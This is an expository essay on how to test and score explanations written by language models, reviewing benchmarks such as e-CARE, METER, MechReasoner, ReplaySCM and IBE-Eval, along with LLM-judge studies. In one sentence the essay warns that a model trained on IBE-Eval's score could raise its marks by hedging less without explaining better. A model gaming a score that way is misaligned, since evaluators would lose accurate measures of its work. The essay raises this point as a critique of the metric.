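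Interpreting a regularity also means knowing when it does not hold. The second friction fact fails when someone rubs together two pieces of ice that are already at their melting point, because the heat melts some of the ice instead of making it warmer. Similarly, the simple genetic pattern assumes that one allele is fully dominant, so it gives the wrong answer for a flower whose hybrids have a colour between those of their parents. Testing a model on such cases shows whether it can recognise when the rule does not apply or can only repeat it.

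A model can also learn a rule and still apply it inconsistently, as Gemma-3-27B did when Karvonen and colleagues gave it a function with misleading input names. The names did not affect the calculation, so they would not have changed the output of a model that had fully abstracted from the wording.

### Transfer to new cases

Kitcher borrows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's observation that students can know every statement of a theory and still be unable to do the exercises at the end of the chapter. He concludes that knowing a theory includes having absorbed its argument patterns. The natural test is then to set an exercise, by checking whether the explanation of one case also works for another.

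If a person or a language model does the exercise, they may rely on what they already know about friction. A theorem prover has no such knowledge. An evaluator could translate the general part of an explanation into logic, add the plain facts of each new case, and see what follows. Suppose there are three cases in which things get warm (another pair of rubbed sticks, a pair of rubbed hands, and sandpaper rubbed on wood) and two in which nothing happens (a pair of sticks lying side by side, and a stone on a shelf). Five possible general statements would give these results:

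| General statement | Warm cases derived, out of 3 | False conclusions, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two friction facts | 3 | 0 |
| Sticks get warm when someone rubs them together | 1 | 0 |
| Objects are made of materials | 0 | 0 |
| Anything made of materials gets warm | 3 | 2 |
| Objects get warm when someone rubs them together | 3 | 0 |

The second column shows which statements are too narrow or empty, and the third shows which one is too broad. Combining the columns would hide some of these differences. "Objects are made of materials" leads to no false conclusions, so it would be counted as right in two cases out of five even though it doesn't mention heat.

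In this version, the evaluator supplies facts such as "a hand is a kind of object", so the test measures the regularity and not the model's ability to abstract. To test both, the evaluator could describe the new case in ordinary words and have the model supply the connecting facts. Translation errors would then affect the result, as they do in other checks that use a prover. The evaluator could also invent a fictional process and give a reader the explanation of one case. Current models can already predict most school science, but the reader couldn't answer questions about a second case of the invented process from general knowledge.

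Analogies allow a simpler test. A grader can ask which of two cases has the same explanation as the rubbed sticks: sticks that get warm beside a campfire, or bicycle brakes that get hot on a long hill. The campfire case has more words and objects in common with the original, but the brakes are an example of the same regularity, that friction produces heat. A system that relies on surface similarity would probably choose the campfire. A good set of questions would also include pairs in which the more similar case is the right one, so that a system couldn't succeed by always choosing the less similar one.

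The last row of the table shows the limit of transfer as a test. "Objects get warm when someone rubs them together" is as general as the friction facts and does as well on all five cases, but it doesn't explain how rubbing produces heat. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs cases where the rubbing stays the same and the friction changes.

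## Testing whether an explanation identifies the causal mechanism

Saying that the sticks are warm because they were rubbed leaves out friction, which links the cause to the effect. In Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining an event means tracing such links. He developed this account in the 1980s, after giving up on statistical relevance as a complete theory.

### Processes and interactions

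For Salmon, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A moving car is a causal process because a scratch on it travels down the road with it. The car's shadow is not, because if a rock distorts its outline, the outline returns to normal once the shadow has passed the rock. A causal interaction happens when two processes meet and both stay changed afterwards, as when two cars collide. An explanation describes the processes and interactions that led to an event, or those the event consists of. Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, because saying that a process *could* carry a mark relies on counterfactual claims, which he wanted to avoid.

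The flagpole case is easy to explain on this account. The pole blocks some of the sunlight travelling towards the ground, and the rest reaches it. No process runs from the shadow back to the pole, so the shadow can't explain the pole's height.

The birth control pills are a harder case for Salmon's account, because they dissolve in Jones's stomach and his blood carries the hormones around his body, and these are all real processes and interactions. The account identifies the right objects but not which of their features matter. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock gave a simpler example of this problem. A player chalks a billiard cue and strikes the white ball, which knocks another ball into a pocket. The cue passes on both momentum and a smudge of blue chalk, so the white ball carries two marks, but only the momentum explains why the other ball moved.

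Tracing every cause would also produce too much detail. The pressure of a gas results from the collisions of an enormous number of molecules, and nobody wants an explanation that follows each one. A grader who gave credit for the amount of causal detail would therefore reward an explanation for mentioning the chalk or for listing every collision.

### Causes and mechanisms

"Friction warmed the sticks" names a cause but doesn't describe the mechanism. Small bumps on the two surfaces catch on each other, bend and spring back, which makes the molecules in the wood move faster, and that faster movement is a higher temperature. People can know a cause without knowing its mechanism. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops the body making certain substances involved in pain. Before then, "she took an aspirin" was a good explanation of why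 a headache went away, even though nobody knew how aspirin worked.

Posner and colleagues adopt a common definition from the philosophy of biology, in which a mechanism consists of organised entities and activities that produce regular changes. They write it as

m = (V, f)

where V is the entities with their properties and f is the activities through which they change. They also count scientific laws as mechanisms that happen to have a very broad scope. This is useful for designing AI systems, which is their purpose, but it is too generous for grading. If V is "objects" and f is "get warm when someone rubs them together", the bare generalisation about rubbing arguably qualifies as a mechanism.

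Requiring every explanation to describe the parts of a mechanism and how they interact would be too strict, since about a quarter of the biology textbook explanations that Valentino and Freitas examined describe no process or mechanism. How much detail an explanation needs depends on what the person asking already takes for granted. A grader can find this out by asking what that person is comparing the event with.

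### Why this rather than that

Every event has countless causes. The sticks got warm partly because a tree grew, someone broke off two branches, and that person had strong enough arms to rub them together, but almost none of this belongs in an answer to why they got warm. Like van Fraassen, the philosopher Peter Lipton held that why-questions usually involve a contrast, and he argued that a good answer cites a cause that is present in the case being explained and has no counterpart in the contrasting case.

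- Why did these sticks get warm, rather than the ones lying beside them? Someone rubbed these.
- Why did these sticks get warm, rather than the greased ones that someone rubbed just as hard? There was more friction between these.

Contrast also helps with the disagreement between Scriven and Hempel about syphilis and paresis. Suppose Jones had syphilis and developed paresis. Syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why Jones developed it rather than Brown, who also had syphilis. Scriven's explanation answers the first question, and Hempel's demand for what made the patient different from others with syphilis makes sense for the second.

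In a multiple-choice question, the wrong answers serve as contrasts to the correct one. In their 2021 study of human-written explanations, Valentino and colleagues asked annotators to identify non-contrastive explanations, meaning those that did not show why the official answer was better when the question had more than one plausible answer. The annotators found that 26.53% of the sampled WorldTree explanations and 49.02% of the QASC ones were non-contrastive, with margins of error of about 12 and 14 percentage points.

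For example, the official answer to one QASC question is that plants require animals for reproduction. The other options include energy, sunlight and nutrients, which plants also need to reproduce, so no correct explanation could rule them out. Valentino and colleagues think QASC's figure is high because a program generated wrong answers to confuse language models, and some of those answers turned out to be right. Many of these failures therefore come from faulty questions.

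The exam's contrast also differs from Lipton's. Explaining why the answer is "animals" rather than "sunlight" requires grounds for preferring one option, whereas explaining why these sticks got warm rather than those requires accounting for a difference between two events. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. To test for causal contrast, an evaluator would have to specify a second event with a different outcome, and neither dataset includes one.

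### e-CARE and its quality score

Du, Ding and colleagues (2022) built *e-CARE* by starting with explanations and collecting questions for them, the reverse of most datasets. They took 19,746 general statements from an existing collection and asked annotators to write a cause and an effect that each statement could explain. Annotators could skip unsuitable statements. The resulting dataset has 21,324 questions and 13,048 unique explanations. Volunteers checked a sample of 200 and judged 89.5% of the explanations valid.

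In one item, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire. The solver has to choose whether it is more likely that his fingers immediately feel burnt or that the block stays the same. The correct answer is that his fingers feel burnt, and the explanation is "Copper is a good thermal conductor." This accounts well for why Tom burnt his fingers when someone holding a piece of wood would not have, but poorly for why he burnt them today and not yesterday, if he had held the same block away from the fire then. It also names only a property of copper, so the reader has to work out the mechanism, which is that heat passes from the flame through the copper to the hand.

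To score generated explanations, Du and colleagues propose a causal explanation quality (CEQ) score. The idea resembles the simulatability gain: a good explanation should make a true causal claim look more likely. If C is the cause, E the effect and X the explanation, then

CEQ = cs(C, E given X) − cs(C, E)

Here cs is causal strength, an estimate of how plausible it is that C causes E. To calculate the first term, the program attaches the explanation to the cause, then to the effect, and keeps the higher result. Causal strength itself comes from pairs of words:

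cs(C, E) = sum of cs(w, v) over all words w in C and v in E ÷ (number of words in C + number of words in E)

cs(w, v) = count(w, v) ÷ (count(w) × count(v)^0.66)

The counts come from a large collection of text, and the exponent adjusts for how common the second word is. The method doesn't need a gold explanation or a trained model.

A serious flaw in the formula is that adding words can raise CEQ even when they are no more relevant than the words already there. In the copper item, the cause has 12 words, the effect 5 and the explanation 6. If every pair of words has a strength of 0.1, causal strength without the explanation is 12 × 5 × 0.1 ÷ 17, or 0.35. With the explanation attached to the effect, it is 12 × 11 × 0.1 ÷ 23, or 0.57, so CEQ is 0.22. This happens because adding words increases the number of pairs faster than it increases the total word count, which the program divides by.

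Word order doesn't affect a CEQ score, and "Copper is a poor thermal conductor" shares five of its six words with the right explanation, "Copper is a good thermal conductor". Which one scores higher depends only on whether "poor" or "good" occurs more often with words like "burnt". CEQ scores the explanation itself, which the stricter tests mostly don't, but it measures association between words, so a false explanation on the right topic could easily score higher than a true one that uses unusual vocabulary.

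### Asking what would happen

Another approach is to give a model a situation and test it on changes to that situation. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which has three levels. Discovery means finding what caused something, intervention means predicting the result of a new action, and counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if the past had been different. Of the ten earlier benchmarks it compares, five test only discovery and two test only counterfactuals. Three test all the levels, but none tests them all on the same text, as METER does for 4,145 texts.

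Its medical example describes a man with a blocked coronary artery, which doctors left untreated for four hours while heart tissue died. The questions are:

- What caused the lack of blood to the heart? (The blockage.)
- What should happen if doctors perform the standard procedure for reopening an artery? (Blood flow returns. "Mortality falls by 50%" would be wrong, because the text doesn't support that number.)
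- Would less tissue have died if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening? (Yes.)

Two of the wrong option types match the classic counterexamples. "Causal reversal" options swap cause and effect, as in the shadow argument. "Irrelevant fact" options are true according to the text but have no causal link to the question, as in the pills example.

| Model, without worked examples | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
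|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

With five options per question, guessing would give 20%. Irrelevant facts caused most of the mistakes in discovery, while at the higher levels the models tended to depart from the text. The answer key may explain part of the decline. Discovery answers came from existing human annotations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the expected outcomes for the other two levels. People then edited and filtered those outcomes, but a judgement about what would have happened is easier to dispute than a cause stated in the text.

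METER tests whether a model can use a causal account that someone else has written. A model could do this well and still write poor explanations of its own. The text also does not contain a complete set of rules for checking an answer.

### MechReasoner: reasoning from a complete set of rules

Freitas, who co-wrote the 2022 preprint, later helped build a benchmark that does supply complete rules. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) uses a simulator to generate 1,120 items about 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal devices. The simulator uses qualitative physics, which records only whether a quantity is negative, zero or positive. Signs alone often leave several outcomes possible, and the simulator keeps all of them, so it can distinguish what might happen from what must happen.

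One type of item asks a model to check a chain of reasoning, which is close to grading an explanation. In an item about two bodies that exchange heat through a conductor, the chain has already established that the heat flow is negative, meaning that heat moves backwards through the conductor. The next thing to work out is the sign of the temperature difference. The usual law of conduction is

heat flow − conductance × temperature difference = 0

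If we know only the signs of the terms, an equation like this can balance only if every term is zero or if at least one is positive and another is negative. The heat flow is negative and conductance is always positive. A negative temperature difference makes the second term positive, so the equation can balance. A difference of zero leaves nothing to offset the negative heat flow. The temperature difference must therefore be negative, so under this law the chain is wrong to conclude "negative or zero".

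The model has to count the faulty steps in 22 to 44 such chains, each with six steps. It returns only the total, so missing a faulty step and wrongly rejecting a good one would cancel out.

The table shows GPT-5.5's results on all six item types. The last column shows scores with partial credit for correct parts of an answer, such as individual labels.

| What the model has to do | Whole answer correct | Partial credit |
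|---|---|---|
| Decide which combinations of component states are possible | 79.7% | 98.4% |
| List the changes of state that can occur | 78.0% | 88.3% |
| Count faulty steps in chains of reasoning | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Decide which repairs will work safely | 62.5% | 87.3% |
| Decide which of 32 short histories could happen | 36.0% | 89.2% |
| Decide which of four claims must hold | 23.1% | 65.6% |

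The claims about what must hold were the hardest. Usually two of the four are true, so marking two at random as true would get all four right about 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better. This is a bad sign for explanation, because "the sticks *had* to get warm" is a stronger claim than "the sticks could have got warm", and a model that confuses them will overstate what a mechanism implies.

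Gusicuma and Freitas sorted the items of each type into four levels of complexity, using measures such as the number of steps or possible changes. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 76.1% at the lowest level to 38.0% at the highest. Average accuracy across all nine models fell from 23.7% to 8.7%. After adjusting for the length of the prompt and the answer, they found that each higher level of complexity still reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 38%.

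The fall could occur even if models understood complicated mechanisms as well as simple ones, because a complex item contains more judgements and one mistake usually makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each step correctly 99% of the time would get all of 132 steps right about 27% of the time, and all of 264 steps about 7% of the time. Gusicuma and Freitas acknowledge that exact scoring compounds errors in this way. The cause of the fall may not matter to someone who needs a reliable safety analysis of a large machine.

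The conditions were also demanding because the models had no tools and the researchers requested low reasoning effort wherever a model offered that setting. An ordinary program that read the same prompts and applied the rules solved all 1,120 items, so a model that could write and run code might do much better. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the comparison, scored 60.9% overall, while the next best, o3, scored 32.2%. This gap suggests that such results go out of date quickly.

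MechReasoner scores a skill that explaining requires, not explanations themselves, and Gusicuma and Freitas list open-ended explanation among the things it leaves out. Some answer formats include a space for the model's rationale, but the scoring program discards it.

### ReplaySCM: finding the mechanism from experiments

Unlike MechReasoner, which gives the model the rules, *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires the model to find them. The answer must be a structural causal model (SCM), which gives a rule for calculating each variable from its direct causes. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, ignoring its rule, and using the other rules to calculate the effects.

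The sticks show why this is stricter than asking for a prediction. Let R mean that someone rubs the sticks, F that there is friction, and W that the sticks get warm. Two possible models are:

| | Rule for F | Rule for W | R on, no intervention | R on, F switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through friction | F = R | W = F | Warm | Not warm |
| Directly from rubbing | F = R | W = R | Warm | Warm |

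Both models fit every observation of ordinary rubbing. Their predictions differ only when someone removes the friction and keeps rubbing, which can be approximated by adding grease.

ReplaySCM has 1,300 items, each based on a hidden causal model with 6 to 10 binary variables. The basic items contain 8 to 11 tables of results, some of them from interventions. The language model has to write a logical rule for every variable that has causes. A program then runs these rules on the tables the language model saw and on eight new interventions. The score depends only on the results, so two rules that are worded differently but behave the same way get the same score.

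In one item, GPT-5.4 had to find the rule for the variable X2. The true rule simplifies to a switch in which X2 copies X7 when X4 is on and copies X1 when X4 is off. GPT-5.4 answered "X6 or X7", and its set of rules fitted every table it had seen. One of the new interventions switched X4 on and X7 off while X6 was on. X2 was off under the true rule, but GPT-5.4's rule predicted that it would be on. X6 was not a cause of X2, and checking the answer against the original tables would not have revealed the error.

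GPT-5.4 made the flagpole mistake on another item. When Batzoglou told it the causal order of the variables, it found a model that worked everywhere. Without the order, it used X1 to calculate X2, although X1 comes after X2 in that order. The two were correlated closely enough for the rule to look reasonable on many rows, but the rule failed on new interventions.

The table shows how often each system both fitted all the tables it saw and got all the new interventions right. In the last column, the system also had to identify which variables have no causes among the others.

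| System | Causal order given | Order hidden | Order and starting variables hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 29.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.4% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.2% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Search program | 59.6% | 53.6% | 56.0% |

Batzoglou ran these models without tools between February and April 2026, so the scores reflect that generation and not the strongest models at the end of the year.

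ReplaySCM also measures the gap between naming causes and giving the mechanism. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 identified direct causes with an F1 of 0.89, a high overlap score, but got the complete set of causes right in only 28% of items. A grader who checked whether an explanation mentioned the right causes would have missed most of these failures.

However, an answer could fail the new interventions through bad luck, because the visible tables often didn't contain enough information to decide between two equally good models. With the order given, the search program found rules that fitted all the visible tables in 98% of items, but it passed the new interventions in only 60%. Batzoglou therefore added tables until they ruled out every rival model that the language models and search programs had found. After that, every language model answer that fitted the visible tables also passed the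 new interventions, so the remaining failures came from not finding a model that fitted. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 53% of items with the order given and 43% with it hidden.

Language models were much better at proposing an alternative to a given model than at finding a model themselves. In a separate task, Batzoglou gave them a model that fitted the tables and asked for a different one that also fitted, and for an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95 of 100 items with the order hidden, although it had found a fitting model by itself in only 11 of the corresponding problems. An evaluator needs this ability to distinguish rubbing from friction, so language models might help design tests of explanations that they could not have produced.

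Of the three stricter benchmarks, ReplaySCM comes closest to scoring the explanation itself, because the answer is a full account of what depends on what. But the account consists of formulas, which can score well even if they are hard to understand. In one item, Grok 4 submitted rules about two and a half times as long as the true ones, and they earned full marks because they gave the right results, although they would have been nearly useless to a student.

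### The need for a known mechanism

The benchmarks can be precise because they test explanations of mechanisms that are already known. e-CARE starts from accepted general statements, MechReasoner from a simulator, and ReplaySCM from rules that a program generated. Open questions have no known mechanism to grade against. For example, doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about how the drugs remove consciousness. Anyone building a simulator to grade explanations of anaesthesia would first have to choose one of the disputed mechanisms.

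ReplaySCM's final score depends only on the results of new interventions, so that part of its method works without a known mechanism. In science, laboratory experiments can supply those results. Posner and colleagues describe research that tested whether AI models trained on single-cell data could predict the effects of disturbing a cell. The models did no better than simple baselines. To find this out, the researchers needed only experimental results that weren't in the models' training data, not a complete theory of gene regulation. Such experiments are expensive, though, and not always possible.

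Several mechanisms can also fit the results of a few experiments, as the search program's failures show. Batzoglou could add tables at almost no cost, while a laboratory would have to pay for each additional experiment. Even after adding enough tables to rule out the known rivals, Batzoglou could not prove that no others remained.

A deeper difficulty is that every ReplaySCM item names all the variables, so the model only has to connect them. If the sticks item recorded only R and W, the rule W = R would be correct under every possible intervention on rubbing, and no test could show that it leaves out friction. Much of the work in explaining something new is thinking of the missing variable. Posner and colleagues make a similar point about causal discovery methods, which usually start from a fixed list of variables even though choosing them is a central part of science.

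To apply this to ordinary prose, an evaluator would also have to turn the prose into rules. "Friction causes the temperature of an object to increase" doesn't mention grease, so the evaluator would have to add that grease reduces friction. That seems fair, since the fact is common knowledge and helps only an explanation that mentions friction. But a language model that does the translation might repair the explanation, as it might when translating for a theorem prover. For example, it might add friction to an explanation that mentions only rubbing.

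## Scoring explanatory virtues and using language models as judges

When nobody knows the mechanism behind an event, people often accept the explanation that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation (IBE). For example, petrified palms have been found inside solid rock where there are now glaciers. A tropical climate would explain why palms once grew there. A rival explanation, that people carried the trunks there, would not explain how they came to be inside the rock. So we infer that the climate was tropical.

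*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) traces inference to the best explanation (IBE) to Charles Peirce, who used the word "abduction" for reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. Gilbert Harman popularised IBE in 1965. IBE extends Peirce's idea by comparing several explanations on qualities such as simplicity, scope and fit with what we already know. Philosophers call these qualities explanatory virtues, and usually include unification among them. Evaluators have tried to score them with formulas and, more recently, by using language models as judges.

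### IBE-Eval's four other scores

IBE-Eval chooses between two explanations that support rival answers to a question. As Dalal and colleagues found, logical consistency alone hardly did better than guessing. Their other scores are:

- proof depth = number of if-then rules the solver uses to get from the premise to the conclusion
- concept drift = number of different nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion
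- coherence = average score of the steps in the stepwise entailment check
- uncertainty = hedging in the assumptions + hedging in the summary

Proof depth and concept drift are meant to measure simplicity, so lower is better. For uncertainty, a classifier rates how confident each sentence sounds, and words such as "may" and "probably" raise the uncertainty score. The scores of all the assumptions are summed in the paper's main text but averaged in its appendix. Unlike an average, a sum grows with the number of steps even if the writer is equally confident about each one.

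A linear regression combines the scores:

total = b₀ + b₁ × consistency + b₂ × depth + b₃ × drift + b₄ × coherence + b₅ × uncertainty

To set the weights, Dalal and colleagues labelled each explanation from the training questions 1 if it supported the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. For a new question, the program picks the explanation with the higher total. The table shows how often this gave the correct answer when GPT-3.5 had written the explanations.

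| Method of choosing | COPA | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 54% |
| Proof depth | 67% | 66% |
| Concept drift | 67% | 66% |
| Coherence | 66% | 56% |
| Uncertainty | 70% | 59% |
| All five scores | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 59% | 43% |
| People | 95% | 90% |

The combined score was right 70% to 74% of the time for explanations by the two Llama 2 models, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tested are from 2023, and a current model asked to choose directly would probably do far better than the GPT-3.5 judge.

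On COPA, hedging alone accounts for 20 of the 27 points by which the full score beat guessing. A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 could often identify the right answer and hedged more when it had to defend the other one. If so, IBE-Eval is detecting the writer's confidence, which helps find the answer but isn't a quality of the explanation. The score would also penalise accurate hedging, such as a doctor's statement that syphilis *may* lead to paresis. And a model trained on the score could raise its marks by hedging less, without explaining anything better.

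The simplicity scores have a problem that bears directly on Valentino and Freitas's objection. Suppose the premise is that someone rubbed two sticks together and the conclusion is that they got warm. Here are two explanations:

| Explanation | Proof depth | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|
| If someone rubs sticks together, their surfaces move against each other. If surfaces move against each other, friction occurs. If friction occurs, the temperature of the sticks rises. If their temperature rises, the sticks get warm. | 4 | 3 (surface, friction, temperature) |
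| If someone rubs sticks together, the sticks get warm. | 1 | 0 |

The bare generalisation scores better on both measures and contains no hedging. Its single step is also likely to get a high coherence score. Dalal and colleagues considered such explanations a risk, but found that choosing one caused fewer than 0.1% of IBE-Eval's errors. However, they were comparing explanations of different answers. A teacher comparing two explanations of the *same* correct answer would often run into the problem, because an explanation that gives a mechanism has to introduce the mechanism's parts.

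Judging by depth alone also makes arguments that don't work look simplest, because the program sets the depth to zero when the solver can't find a proof, and every successful proof is deeper than that. The weight on consistency can partly correct this.

### What IBE-Eval's results validate

Because the regression was trained on answer labels, it gave each virtue whatever weight helped to predict the correct answer. An explanation counted as a success or a failure in training depending on whether its answer was correct, regardless of how well it explained that answer. The 77% figure is therefore evidence that certain features of a text predict whether its conclusion is right. Valentino and Freitas raise the separate question of whether explanations with those features also explain better.

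Dalal and colleagues also compared IBE-Eval with human judgement. Two people read 100 pairs of explanations without seeing the questions or correct answers, and chose the more plausible explanation in each pair. IBE-Eval had a correlation of 0.64 with their judgements. The GPT-3.5 judge's correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. The two raters agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.68. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.)

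This comparison adds less than it seems to, because the raters chose the explanation of the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so agreeing with them was almost the same as getting the answer right. They also co-wrote the paper and knew what the study was about.

IBE-Eval does not check facts, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write an explanation that is logically consistent but false. All five scores depend only on the wording of the explanation and the question, and on what the classifiers learned in training. "Friction cools objects" might therefore get a lower coherence score if the classifier detects the mistake, but an error in a subject its training covered poorly could easily pass.

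### Virtues for explanations of neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a broader list of virtues for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They do so partly because two research teams had found plausible but incompatible mechanisms for how the same network did the same task, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them.

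The Explanatory Virtues Framework first requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. It then compares explanations by virtues from several philosophical traditions. The main ones are below, where E is the explanation, x is the data the researchers already have, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual observations.

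| Virtue | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(x given E) |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) |
| Co-explanation | log [P(x given E) ÷ (P(x₁ given E) × P(x₂ given E) × …)] |
| Unification | The co-explanation we should expect if E is true |
| Consistency | Whether E contains a contradiction |
| Simplicity | Number of entities, length of the description, or length of the shortest program that produces it |
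| Being hard to vary | Whether every small change to E lowers log P(x given E) − complexity of E |
| Lawfulness | Whether E appeals to general laws |

This gives unification a formula, which Kitcher's account lacked, but the formula measures something narrower than Kitcher had in mind. Suppose an explanation gives rubbed sticks and rubbed hands each a 50% chance of getting warm, and adds that either both get warm or neither does. If both get warm, the joint probability is 0.5 and the product of the separate probabilities is 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, co-explanation is log (0.5 ÷ 0.25), or 1. The friction facts, together with the information that someone rubbed both pairs, make the warmth certain in each case, so co-explanation is log (1 ÷ 1), or 0.

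The friction facts therefore score lower than a statement that the two events go together for no stated reason. The formula rewards explanations that make one observation informative about another, and once both are certain, neither is informative about the other. The formula works better for an explanation that leaves some quantity unknown. If we know the form of Newton's law but not the strength of the Earth's gravity, timing a falling stone helps us predict how long the Moon takes to orbit. The framework would still reject the empty statement about sticks and hands, but only because it separately requires a causal chain.

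The physicist David Deutsch argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that we can change little in it without spoiling it. This criterion rules out another of the old counterexamples, "Men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant," because deleting the words about pills makes the statement simpler and no less accurate. The inference from a shadow to a flagpole's height is harder to rule out because it is accurate and compact, and small changes would only make it worse.

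Some of the measures are also hard to calculate. No program can compute the length of the shortest program for every text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that counting entities requires deciding what qualifies as an entity. Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

They used a rubric based on the virtues to assess four approaches:

- clustering, which groups similar patterns of activity
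- sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features
- causal circuit analysis, which looks for the connected parts responsible for a behaviour
- Compact Proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a guarantee about its performance.

They concluded that interpretability methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. They considered Compact Proofs promising because it takes many of the virtues into account. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a performance guarantee close to what the network really achieves, so the method tests simplicity and accuracy together.

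These assessments apply to whole methods. Researchers can use the framework to identify what their methods leave out, but it doesn't yet provide a score for a paragraph written by a language model. They would first have to work out how probable the paragraph makes each observation, and ordinary prose rarely includes probabilities.

### Lovely and likely explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as reliable signs that an explanation is true, but Peter Lipton's work on inference to the best explanation shows why that can't be taken for granted. In his terms, a "likely" explanation is probably true, and a "lovely" one would give us a lot of understanding if it were true. "Opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep" is very likely but not lovely. A conspiracy theory that ties together dozens of unrelated events can be lovely but very unlikely.

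Loveliness and likeliness often conflict. "Someone rubbed the sticks" is at least as probable as "someone rubbed the sticks, and friction between their surfaces made the molecules move faster", because the second statement adds claims that could be false. But the second statement also explains more. Lipton thought scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, which works only if the lovelier explanations they consider tend to be true.

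*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that language models weaken this connection. Developers train models to produce text that people find compelling, so the models may excel at lovely explanations that are unlikely to be true. Chacón Sartori tested this by having models improve computer systems and explain their choices. An explanation counted as grounded if the mechanism it described matched the measurable changes.

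In compiler optimisation, where the model could observe little of what affected a program's speed, its actions scored 31 percentage points higher than its explanations. When it tuned the settings of a machine learning system, it could observe more, and its explanations scored 30 points higher than its actions. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. The gap between actions and explanations shifted by 61 points from one task to the other, but this estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 33 to 91, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the pattern may not extend beyond these two tasks.

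The second task counts against the claim that models produce loveliness without likeliness, since many of its explanations were right. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that a reader can't tell a true explanation from a false one by how coherent it sounds. That alone is a problem for any score based only on the text.

Making an explanation lovelier can even introduce errors. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that explanations of a model's predictions should read as connected stories and not as lists. They found that text which merely repeats itself can match or beat real explanations on standard measures of language quality, and they propose seven new measures. One is based on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict:

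continuity = (perplexity with the sentences shuffled − perplexity in the original order) ÷ perplexity in the original order

A story should become much harder to predict when someone shuffles its sentences, while a list should change less.

In their own example, a model predicts that a 22-year-old who wants to borrow 3,632 euros is a good credit risk. A tool called SHAP assigns each fact about the applicant a positive or negative share of the prediction. In the story version, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, and other facts then pull the decision back. SHAP values are contributions to a total and have no order, so they don't support this sequence of steps. The story is easier to follow than the list of SHAP values, but it includes claims about the model's reasoning that nobody has checked.

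### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge is a language model that rates explanations or chooses the better of two. It doesn't need a gold explanation or a translation into logic, and evaluators can use it to assess qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as unification. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings, and their results in 2026 varied widely.

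*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from tools such as SHAP on eight qualities, including clarity, usefulness for taking action, and faithfulness. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.693 with those of 48 people. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined whether quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, makes the model's explanations worse. That study also recruited 48 people, but found no significant correlation between their ratings and those of LLM judges.

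Two other studies help explain the difference. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, compared a judge's ratings of explanations of how models had classified images with those of three researchers. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared average human and judge scores for five models.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Result |
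|---|---|---|
| Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues | 32 averages: four explanations, each rated on eight qualities | 0.693, significant |
| Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues | Ratings from 192 trials, separately for each of nine qualities | Above 0.60 for six qualities |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | Average scores of five models | Up to 0.67, not significant |
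| Wang and colleagues | Ratings of explanations from full and compressed versions of the same models | Weak, sometimes negative, never significant |

The correlations of 0.693 and 0.67 are almost the same size, and only one is significant because they are based on different numbers of data points. With five models, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed.

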